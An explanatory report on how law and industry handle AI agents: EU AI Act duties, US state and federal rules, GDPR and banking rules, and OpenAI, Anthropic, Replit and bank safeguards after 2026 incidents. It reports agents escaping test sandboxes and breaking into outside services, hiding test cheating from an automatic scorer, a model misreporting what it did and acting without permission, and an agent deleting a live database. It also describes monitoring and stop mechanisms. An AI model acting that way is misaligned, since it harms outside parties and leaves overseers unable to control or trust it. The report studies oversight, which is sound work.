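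Article 14 requires a specific approval step in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm the match. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 suits agents badly because it relies on people being able to follow a system's behaviour as it happens and to halt or reverse it. An agent that has taken irreversible actions may have no safe state to return to. They also find that the Act requires developers to specify oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to carry them out. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, monitor the system and suspend its use if a risk appears. The gap may be smaller than Gardhouse and colleagues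 suggest, because deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, which could include the oversight measures.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) add in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, although controlling an agent depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automatic logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but a log only helps someone find the 300 letters afterwards.

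The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is more specific about approval steps. It would cover, among other things, agents that make purchases for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer would have to choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price) or none. If the agent's supplier earns a commission on a purchase, the consumer would have to confirm it regardless of that choice. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to the proposal, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

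### Design before supervision

The European Commission's *Article 9* bears more directly on technical limits. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and deal with them in a set order. The developer must first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible, then add control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and any training they need. Supervision comes late in this order because, under Article 14, it is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements.

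Preventing the college's agent from sending an applicant anyone else's files would be a design measure. Telling the admissions officer to check the attachments would be information for the deployer, and should not be enough on its own if a feasible limit would prevent the leak. The developer must also update its risk assessment with data from the agent's use, so a leak at one college becomes a known risk that the developer has to address for every college using the agent.

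This is the closest the Act comes to requiring technical limits after a known failure. It names no particular limit and requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", which leaves the developer considerable room. Legislators had considered a stricter version that would have required developers to reduce risks as far as possible. Under the final text, the developer could argue that better supervision had already made leaks rare enough, and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain why.

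### Duties after a failure

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse data on how each high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The phrase "reason to consider" also covers a developer that received complaints and never read them.

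*Article 73* of the EU AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must normally report within 15 days of the date it, or sometimes the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

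Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the college tells the developer that the developer's agent has sent one applicant's medical records to another applicant. If this is a serious incident, the developer must report it no later than 16 March. While investigating, the developer must inform the authorities before changing the agent in a way that could obscure the cause. The college does not have to wait for any of this before restricting the agent's account.

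A known failure therefore triggers new duties, but the Act lets the developer choose the correction. The developer might add a technical limit, retrain the model or improve the officer's screen, as long as it follows the order in Article 9.

### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but these articles apply only to high-risk systems. Because the EU did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the two articles probably have little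 effect until those rules apply.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, but developers often replace the model inside an agent within months, and a regulator might well treat that as a significant change.

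An agent's risk classification depends on the purpose its developer intends. Under draft guidelines that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that colleges could use the agent to choose students.

### Models still under test

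Most of the serious incidents in 2026 happened during tests, where the rules on high-risk systems are of little help. The Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that since 2 August 2025 developers of these models have had to notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the reporting duty in Article 55 resembles the one for high-risk systems.

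Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate these models and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, suggests "cyber and physical access controls" for this purpose. These controls mainly protect the model from theft, leaks and misuse, rather than protecting other companies from the model, although a well-built sandbox can do both.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives more detail. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and must restrict or withhold any model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Possible safeguards in the code include access controls and gradual release. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that it offers little concrete guidance on supervising agents and does not discuss emergency stops.

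*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson who said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask developers to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

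It is less clear whether those powers cover a model that has never been on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus, because the Act is product legislation, designed around placing things on the market. Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exception applies to an agent that escapes from a sandbox, since it reaches the real world without its developer intending to test it there.

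Market withdrawal is also a poor remedy when the model isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He thinks regulators should clarify what they can demand, which might include restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed its safety problems.

Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of questions to developers. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their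 safety practices. It also asked about claims that newer models are harder to monitor. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers tell it.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally.

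Developers choose their own safeguards, but they must then follow the frameworks they write, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A commitment in a framework is therefore legally binding, whether it concerns human supervision, such as having staff monitor every test, or a technical limit, such as giving test machines no route to the internet. This may tempt developers to promise less, though they must also publish their frameworks.

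The duty to report under SB 53 is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the agents tried to hide their cheating mainly from an automatic scorer, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report under this law.

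New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor checking compliance can discover that a company has broken its promises, but does not assess whether those promises were good enough. Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks. Such a channel might help when one team knows about a danger and the people in charge do not, as happened at OpenAI.

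None of these state laws requires a particular access limit. They are aimed at developers of the most advanced models, so they impose no duties on the furniture shop.

### Federal measures

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no penalty under its terms.

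The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which it has long applied to poor data security. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation creates no new duty to restrict agents.

One of those cases, *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), shows how earlier failures can put a company on notice. Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected this argument and remarked that, at least after the second attack, Wyndham had notice that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC could make the same argument against a developer whose agents had escaped twice. It would also have to show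 substantial injury to consumers, which is harder when the victim is another company.

Congress may eventually go further. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals, none of which has become law, for independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. A mandatory shutdown mechanism would come closest to a technical limit, though how close would depend largely on whether it had to work without waiting for a person to act.

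### Finance and personal data

Financial regulators generally apply their existing rules to agents. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that FINRA and the federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to deal with unauthorised actions, mishandled data and poor supervision. A firm that gives an employee's work to an agent keeps all its legal obligations. Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise firms to test powerful agents regularly, including by trying to talk them into exceeding their authority. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that regulators in the United States and Europe are also examining whether banks could recover from a serious disruption.

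Some financial rules, including the Market Access Rule that Knight Capital broke, require access limits outright. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to allow only the access to their systems and data that approved activities need. This is close to a statutory version of least privilege. A bank that gave a customer-service agent unrestricted access to its payment system would have trouble complying, even if someone supervised the agent constantly.

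The FTC's Safeguards Rule similarly requires lenders and other non-bank financial businesses, including shops that issue their own credit cards, to restrict each authorised user to the customer information that user needs. The FTC wrote the rule with people and companies in mind, and it isn't settled whether an AI agent is itself an authorised user. A shop would gain little by arguing that its agent is not one, because it would then have given customer data to something unauthorised.

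Data-protection law is the most relevant to the furniture shop. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in a similar form, requires organisations by default to use only the personal data each purpose needs and to limit who can access it accordingly. They must also take security measures that suit the risk, considering cost and the state of the art, and test them regularly. The shop let its agent open every customer's record, so it was probably in breach before the leak.

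The shop must also notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must keep a record of the leak and its response. If a second schedule leaked and the record mentioned only a reminder to the clerk, the authority would probably ask why nobody had changed the agent's permissions. The GDPR comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a technical limit here, though it does not rule out relying on supervision alone.

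### When official guidance becomes binding

The guidance from Singapore's IMDA and from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends least privilege for agents but is not legally binding by itself. US federal agencies, however, are legally required to use a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For systems where a breach would do moderate or serious damage, the catalogue requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent fits that description well, although NIST wrote it before such agents existed.

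A federal department that runs an agent on such a system must therefore limit the agent's access, even if nothing has gone wrong. A private company has to do so only if a contract or another rule makes it follow the catalogue. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information face a similar requirement.

### The main rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | Human supervision | Access limits | After a known failure | In force |
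|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers, with some duties for deployers | Required | Safer design where feasible, with no limit named | Correct the system; report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Developers | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, apart from protecting the model | Report serious incidents | August 2025 |
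| California SB 53 | Large developers | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises | Report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody legally | Through internal controls | None known | No legal duty | Signed September 2026 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | Part of general risk management | Required | Report major incidents | January 2025 |
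| GDPR | Most organisations that use personal data | Depends on the risk | Required by default for personal data | Report most data breaches | May 2018 |

The older rules can be more specific because they protect something definite. To keep customer records private, for example, a legislator can require firms to limit who opens them. An AI law has to cover agents that sort college applications, write software and buy furniture, and no single list of permissions would suit them all.

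### Whether the law should prescribe limits

Critics of detailed technical mandates say such rules go out of date. The EU first proposed its AI Act in 2021, before capable agents were in wide use, and in 2026 it had to postpone the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A law requiring companies to block the flaw that OpenAI's agents used in early July would have been obsolete within two days, because the agents found another.

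Mandates also cost money, and a small firm may pay almost as much as a large one to prove compliance. One reason the EU gave for the Omnibus was that compliance burdens were heavier than it had expected.

A third objection is that compliance can create false confidence. Before Anthropic discovered its incidents, both it and Irregular believed that the test machines had no internet access. An inspector with a checklist might have accepted their word that the tests ran in isolation without verifying it.

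Supporters of regulation reply that a law can set the required outcome and let developers choose the method. It could require that an agent under test be unable to reach outsiders' systems, and that the developer prove this by trying to break out of the test environment. Such a law would not have become outdated when the second flaw was discovered, and the required test would probably have exposed Anthropic's missing barrier. The Market Access Rule already works roughly this way, since it does not specify what software brokers must use.

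The EU has just adopted another rule of this kind. From 2 December 2026, the rule bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct any misuse that users report. The EU lists filters, usage restrictions and other possible measures, but does not require any particular one. A developer that learns of a way around its safeguards must take reasonable steps to correct it.

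Outcome rules can leave a company unsure what it has to do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security as too vague to enforce. A law requiring developers to keep their agents "under control" would invite the same objection. A ban on accessing outside systems during a test is much clearer, because an inspector can check compliance.

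Some outcomes, such as keeping one customer's data from reaching another, are easy to state but hard to achieve. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards for high-risk agents and guidance from the AI Office on what counts as adequate protection against loss of control. Regulators can revise these documents faster than legislators can amend a statute, but the EU's delays in producing standards suggest that this may not be fast enough.

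## What developers and banks changed after the failures

Regulators have mostly let companies choose their own safeguards, so the changes companies made after a failure are evidence of what they think necessary. The evidence is imperfect because a company may also restrict its agents with customers or a future lawsuit in mind. OpenAI, which has published the most detail, changed its safeguards twice in the summer of 2026, hurriedly in early July and more thoroughly after the Hugging Face breach.

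### OpenAI's July repairs and August plan

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI treated the break-in at its package service as a fault in that service. It added technical limits, but each addressed only something agents had already done, and they held for less than two days. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

OpenAI imposed much broader restrictions after 20 July. It says it blocked the ExploitGym test entirely, required every research sandbox to run in a virtual machine, and at first denied the sandboxes all outbound network access. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

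In its action plan of 26 August, OpenAI assumes that any single sandbox, service or computer may fail, perhaps because of an undiscovered flaw. The plan restricts outbound connections to approved destinations and forbids high-risk work from reaching the internet "transitively", meaning through another system that is online. If OpenAI had enforced that rule on 8 July, the second flaw in the package service would have been much less useful to the agents.

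High-risk code must also run behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of machines, and an agent has to get past both. OpenAI is also regularly using its own models to attack these controls, because engineers often open gaps by accident when they change something else.

For the furniture shop, the July repairs would be like moving the one delivery schedule that leaked. The August plan would be like removing the agent's access to the delivery system, so it would no longer matter where anyone saved the schedule.

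OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to misalignment, because the models resorted to unwanted strategies to solve hard tasks. The new explanation justifies broader limits, since a model that has learned to look for ways around obstacles will probably look for another security flaw after engineers fix the first.

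Some measures in the August plan were still unfinished when OpenAI published it. The technical report lists the measures under "Changes made", but it describes OpenAI as still narrowing network access and developing a tool to shut down evaluations across the company.

### Stronger supervision in the same plan

OpenAI expanded its supervision at the same time. Before July it had monitored only some of its models' work with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a new monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions and can alert a person.

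OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This reverses the default that OpenAI's staff applied on 27 June, when they understood what the agents were doing and still let the run continue. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because the alert was not false. The rule still allows an hour between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause, which is longer than Knight Capital's entire trading failure. It is also company policy, so it depends on staff following it under pressure. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people alerted do not respond.

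The monitoring requires substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored.

The August plan also addresses the failure to pass on warnings inside the company. It calls for rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run or let it restart. Supporters of human supervision would recommend similar rules.

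### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI also stopped some work while it rebuilt its safeguards. Immediately after the breach, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each project before letting the project resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

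Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue a project until it met the new requirements, however long that took, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A significant number of projects involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving projects to the new systems.

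The breach was only one reason for the August pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI might therefore have paused some of this work even if no agent had escaped.

OpenAI paused again after an agent reached the internet on 20 September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

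Both faults would weaken human supervision. The shop's clerk cannot refuse a message if the agent never asks her to approve it, and she cannot rely on the agent's report of whether it sent one. An approval step enforced by the mail server would solve the first problem, and independent logs would help with the second. OpenAI instead chose to withhold the model, in line with the most restrictive of the three views in the dispute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

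### Safety cases and the November account

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers work towards making a safety case before they train their most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In a safety case for its agent, the furniture shop might claim that the agent cannot send one customer's data to another, explain which limits prevent this, and attach the results of tests in which the agent tried to do it.

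The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides OpenAI's proposal into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes removing faulty tasks from the training data and penalising models that exploit their test environments. This training acts inside the model, as an instruction does, so it is neither a technical limit nor supervision.

OpenAI recommends having partly trained versions of a new model attack the sandbox, after analyzing whether that is safe. This tests the sandbox against a model similar to the one it will have to contain. The developer should also attack every service the model could reach during training. A thorough test of this kind might have found the flaws in OpenAI's package service before the agents did.

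For monitoring, OpenAI's proposal recommends records that nobody can alter, and an alert that contacts a person and automatically pauses the run. In August, OpenAI had given staff half an hour to decide whether to pause. Under the proposal, the run would already be paused while they investigated. OpenAI made the recommendation nine days after an expected automatic stop had failed, so the automatic pause needs testing.

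The proposal covers only reinforcement learning and does not apply when employees or customers use a finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can appear with each more capable model. thezvi is unsure whether the measures would be enough, but thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full.

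By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI says the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This rule is simpler than the August plan, which still allowed fetching live web pages for some lower-risk research on a case-by-case basis.

According to the November account, once a trained model passes a safety review, OpenAI employees can give it wider access, including to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. The strictest access limits therefore apply while OpenAI knows least about a model, and supervision partly replaces them later.

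### Who has checked OpenAI's changes

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from OpenAI. None of the outside organisations named in its technical report had the job of checking the whole plan. JFrog helped reproduce the flaws in its own software and confirm that the repairs worked. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked important findings of the investigation and helped identify improvements, but it was retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

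| Measure | Kind of safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the package service | Technical limit | JFrog confirmed the patches |
| Network restrictions and virtual machines | Technical limit | OpenAI's own tests; an agent got past the network restrictions on 20 September |
| Wider monitoring with alerts at any hour | Supervision | OpenAI's replay of the July breach; a fast alert on 20 September |
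| Rule to pause unless the alert is false | Supervision | The run of 20 September continued for about two and a half hours |
| Control Room, the central stop service | Carries out a stop ordered by a person or a monitor | OpenAI's own figure of 35 seconds |
| Alignment training | Neither | OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor |

Two internal bodies also review this work. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's safety leaders. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is further removed from the researchers but still part of the same organisation. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could set a common standard, although its founders would be among the companies it covered.

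### Anthropic, Replit and Amazon

After its own incidents, Anthropic similarly halted its cyber evaluations, paused training and built its tool for blocking apparent escape attempts. The pause gave Anthropic time, and the tool is a technical limit that can stay in place after work resumes. The incidents stemmed from a failure to check whether a test machine was connected to the internet, and neither measure would replace that check.

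Replit changed its product after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced within days that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. This separation is a technical limit aimed at that failure. Masad also said that Replit was working on a planning mode, in which a customer could discuss a project with the agent without risking the code. This mode would let the system enforce a ban on changes, which Lemkin could only give as an instruction.

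After its December 2025 outage, Amazon said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second engineer now has to approve it. This form of human supervision is stronger than telling the agent to ask first, provided that the system refuses access without that approval.

### What the banks changed

Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that several large and mid-sized American banks had set up teams to study how OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions placed on them and to look for similar weaknesses in the banks' own systems. According to the newspaper's sources, no bank had suffered such an incident.

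The newspaper describes its unnamed sources only as coming from banking and industry. Four said that banks were separating their agents from critical systems and improving their ability to detect and stop harmful activity. Two said that banks were restricting agents' credentials and keeping test systems apart from daily operations. Only one said that banks now limit how long an agent can keep working, and only one said that they limit how much work it can do. The report is therefore better evidence of a general move towards separating agents from critical systems than of either limit.

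Four sources also said that banks were reviewing "kill switches", which would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had started. If the furniture shop switches off its agent on a Saturday, customers wait until Monday for a reply, but a bank that switches off its fraud-detection agent may let stolen money through. One source said that banks were testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. Backups also make supervision more effective, because staff are more likely to stop an agent if the bank can manage without it.

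Banks have also been improving their records so investigators can see which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. They are keeping those records and important passwords out of the agent's reach. Naresh Raheja, an independent risk specialist who used to work for a federal banking regulator, said banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal.

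One source said banks were treating agents more like employees, apparently meaning only that each agent has defined credentials, permissions and limits. JPMorgan Chase has advised firms to avoid comparing agents to employees, but this narrower meaning would not conflict with the bank's advice on accountability.

Three sources said that some of the access controls existed before the breach and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. Banks also have legal duties to protect customer data. The breach may therefore have led banks to enforce existing rules more carefully without changing their view of what the rules should be.

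### How much industry practice proves

These changes are good evidence that access limits are feasible, at least for large organisations. If OpenAI can train its most advanced models without live internet access, a competitor cannot easily claim that training this way is impossible. It could still claim that the burden is too great, since OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research. Replit's separate databases are a better guide for small deployers, because customers get that limit from the toolmaker and don't have to build it themselves.

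It is harder to tell whether companies think the limits are necessary, because they had other reasons to act. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a series of disclosures that began with OpenAI's on 21 July and included others from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute by 5 August. Within days, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also reported to have left its sandbox to look up answers. A developer that announced no new safeguards that month would have attracted attention. OpenAI published its November account two days after California sued it.

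A measure is stronger evidence of a company's beliefs if the company would have been unlikely to take it just for appearances. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company considers access limits necessary. A company that does would announce new limits 95 per cent of the time, and one that only wants to reassure the public would do so 80 per cent of the time. An announcement would raise the observer's estimate only to 54 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Now suppose a company that considers the limits necessary would stop important training for 11 days 60 per cent of the time, and one that only wants to reassure the public would do so 10 per cent of the time. Such a pause would raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10)).

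By this reasoning, OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled release are more convincing than its published plans. But a pause shows that OpenAI thought its existing safeguards were inadequate, not what it thought was missing. A company might also accept a long pause because it fears a lawsuit. Its conduct would still be some evidence of what its lawyers expect a court to consider reasonable care, though American courts usually do not accept a later repair as proof of fault.

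The agreement between companies is also weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. The banks studied OpenAI's breach, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI misunderstood its own failure, others may have copied the mistake. In late September, Nvidia announced an open-source platform for containing agents, and companies may adopt such products partly because they are easy to install.

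None of this shows that the limits work. OpenAI presumably thought its 6 July repairs were adequate, since it restarted the tests the next day. The 20 September escape happened less than a month after OpenAI published its action plan. The banks have not released figures on how often their new restrictions block anything harmful. Without a record of attempts, it is unclear whether a bank with no incidents has effective limits or an agent that never tested them.

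OpenAI and the banks strengthened supervision while restricting agents' access, adding monitoring and clearer ways to stop an agent. Amazon added a human approval step. In its November account, OpenAI says the breach showed why it "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

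## How the answer varies with capability, autonomy and setting

Under OpenAI's November rules, a finished model can have wider access than one still in training, so the company evidently doesn't think one rule fits every agent, or even the same model at every stage. Others go further and say that neither supervision nor technical limits are better in general, because the people who favour each are thinking of different agents. For example, a clerk can check the work of an agent that writes ten catalogue descriptions a day, but nobody can check each order from a program that sends 1,000 a second.

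However, telling the furniture shop's manager "it depends" is of little use without saying what the answer depends on, clearly enough that two people with the same facts would choose the same safeguards before anything goes wrong. It depends mostly on the agent's capability, its autonomy and the setting in which it works.

### Three variables

Capability is what an agent could do if it tried. Autonomy is how much it does between human decisions. The setting covers what the agent can access, whom it can hurt and whether anyone can undo the harm.

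Capability, autonomy and setting can each change without the others. If the developer puts a better model into a shop's e-mail agent, only capability rises. If the manager then lets the agent send ordinary replies unread, only autonomy rises. If the manager connects it to the payroll, only the setting changes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can have a lot of autonomy, running all day unsupervised, and still do almost no damage.

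Capability, autonomy and setting determine how much harm an agent could do and how many chances people have to stop it, but they don't describe how likely it is to misbehave. A documented failure provides some evidence of that likelihood and, as the Hand formula suggests, changes the answer most when the stakes are moderate.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, each named after the user's role. Suppose a clerk wants to know why sofas keep arriving late.

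At level 1 she is the operator. She decides what to look into, and the agent helps when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the investigation, asking for her views along the way, and she can request changes but may be unable to make them herself. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 she is an observer, who can read the log and press an emergency switch but has no other control.

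The paper recommends level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions. It says the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but makes exceptions for closed environments where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

These levels describe how a developer designed the agent to be used, which may differ from how people use it. For example, an approver who accepts every request without reading it is in practice an observer.

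Other scales define the levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one whose top level is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The survey also says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent only has to work with nobody able to redirect it to count as fully autonomous, and OpenAI's test agents came close to that in July. Anyone who wants to ban full autonomy therefore has to specify which scale they are using.

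### Four agents

The table describes four agents by capability, autonomy and setting. The details are invented, except that the last agent resembles the models in the 2026 incidents.

| Agent | Capability | Autonomy | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant on a backed-up copy | Skilled programmer | Level 3 or 4 | A copy of the shop's website, with no live passwords |
| Agent with write access to a live database | The same | The same | Orders that the shop is using |
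| Bank's payment agent | Good at one narrow job | Level 4 for large payments, level 5 for the rest | Customers' money, often impossible to recover |
| Cyber-capable model under test, filters off | Can find and exploit unknown flaws | Level 5 | A sandbox, with strangers at risk if it fails |

Supervision is enough for the coding assistant before any failure has occurred, because the shop's web designer reads its changes before they go live and can restore last night's backup if it deletes everything. Such a deletion gives little reason to change this arrangement, beyond checking that the agent cannot reach the backup.

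Code written in the copy can still cause harm once the designer publishes it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites research in which about 40 per cent of the programs that Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for security-sensitive tasks contained vulnerabilities. It also cites a study in which programmers with AI help wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Today's models may do better, but a designer who has already published one dangerous flaw shouldn't rely only on reading the code more carefully, and could add an automatic security test that blocks publication of code that fails.

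Suppose the designer gives the same agent a password to the live order database because changing delivery dates by hand is slow. Only the setting has changed, but one command can now alter every order in under a second. That is too fast for him to stop a mistake by watching, so he has to approve changes beforehand. Approval can work if his screen shows that a command will change 6,200 orders when he expected 40. Supervision can therefore be enough before a failure if the system holds large changes for his approval and the shop can restore its data.

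Backups protect the live database less well than they protect the copy. Restoring last night's version loses today's orders, and errors that nobody notices end up in the backups too. If the agent has been entering wrong dates for five weeks and the shop keeps backups for thirty days, every backup contains wrong dates.

A documented failure affects the answer most. Once an agent has deleted live records against instructions, as Replit's did, the shop knows that instructions may not stop it and that the harm is serious. Blocking deletions and giving the agent a separate copy of the records would be a small burden. Reasonable care would probably require such a limit, even if the designer promised to pay closer attention.

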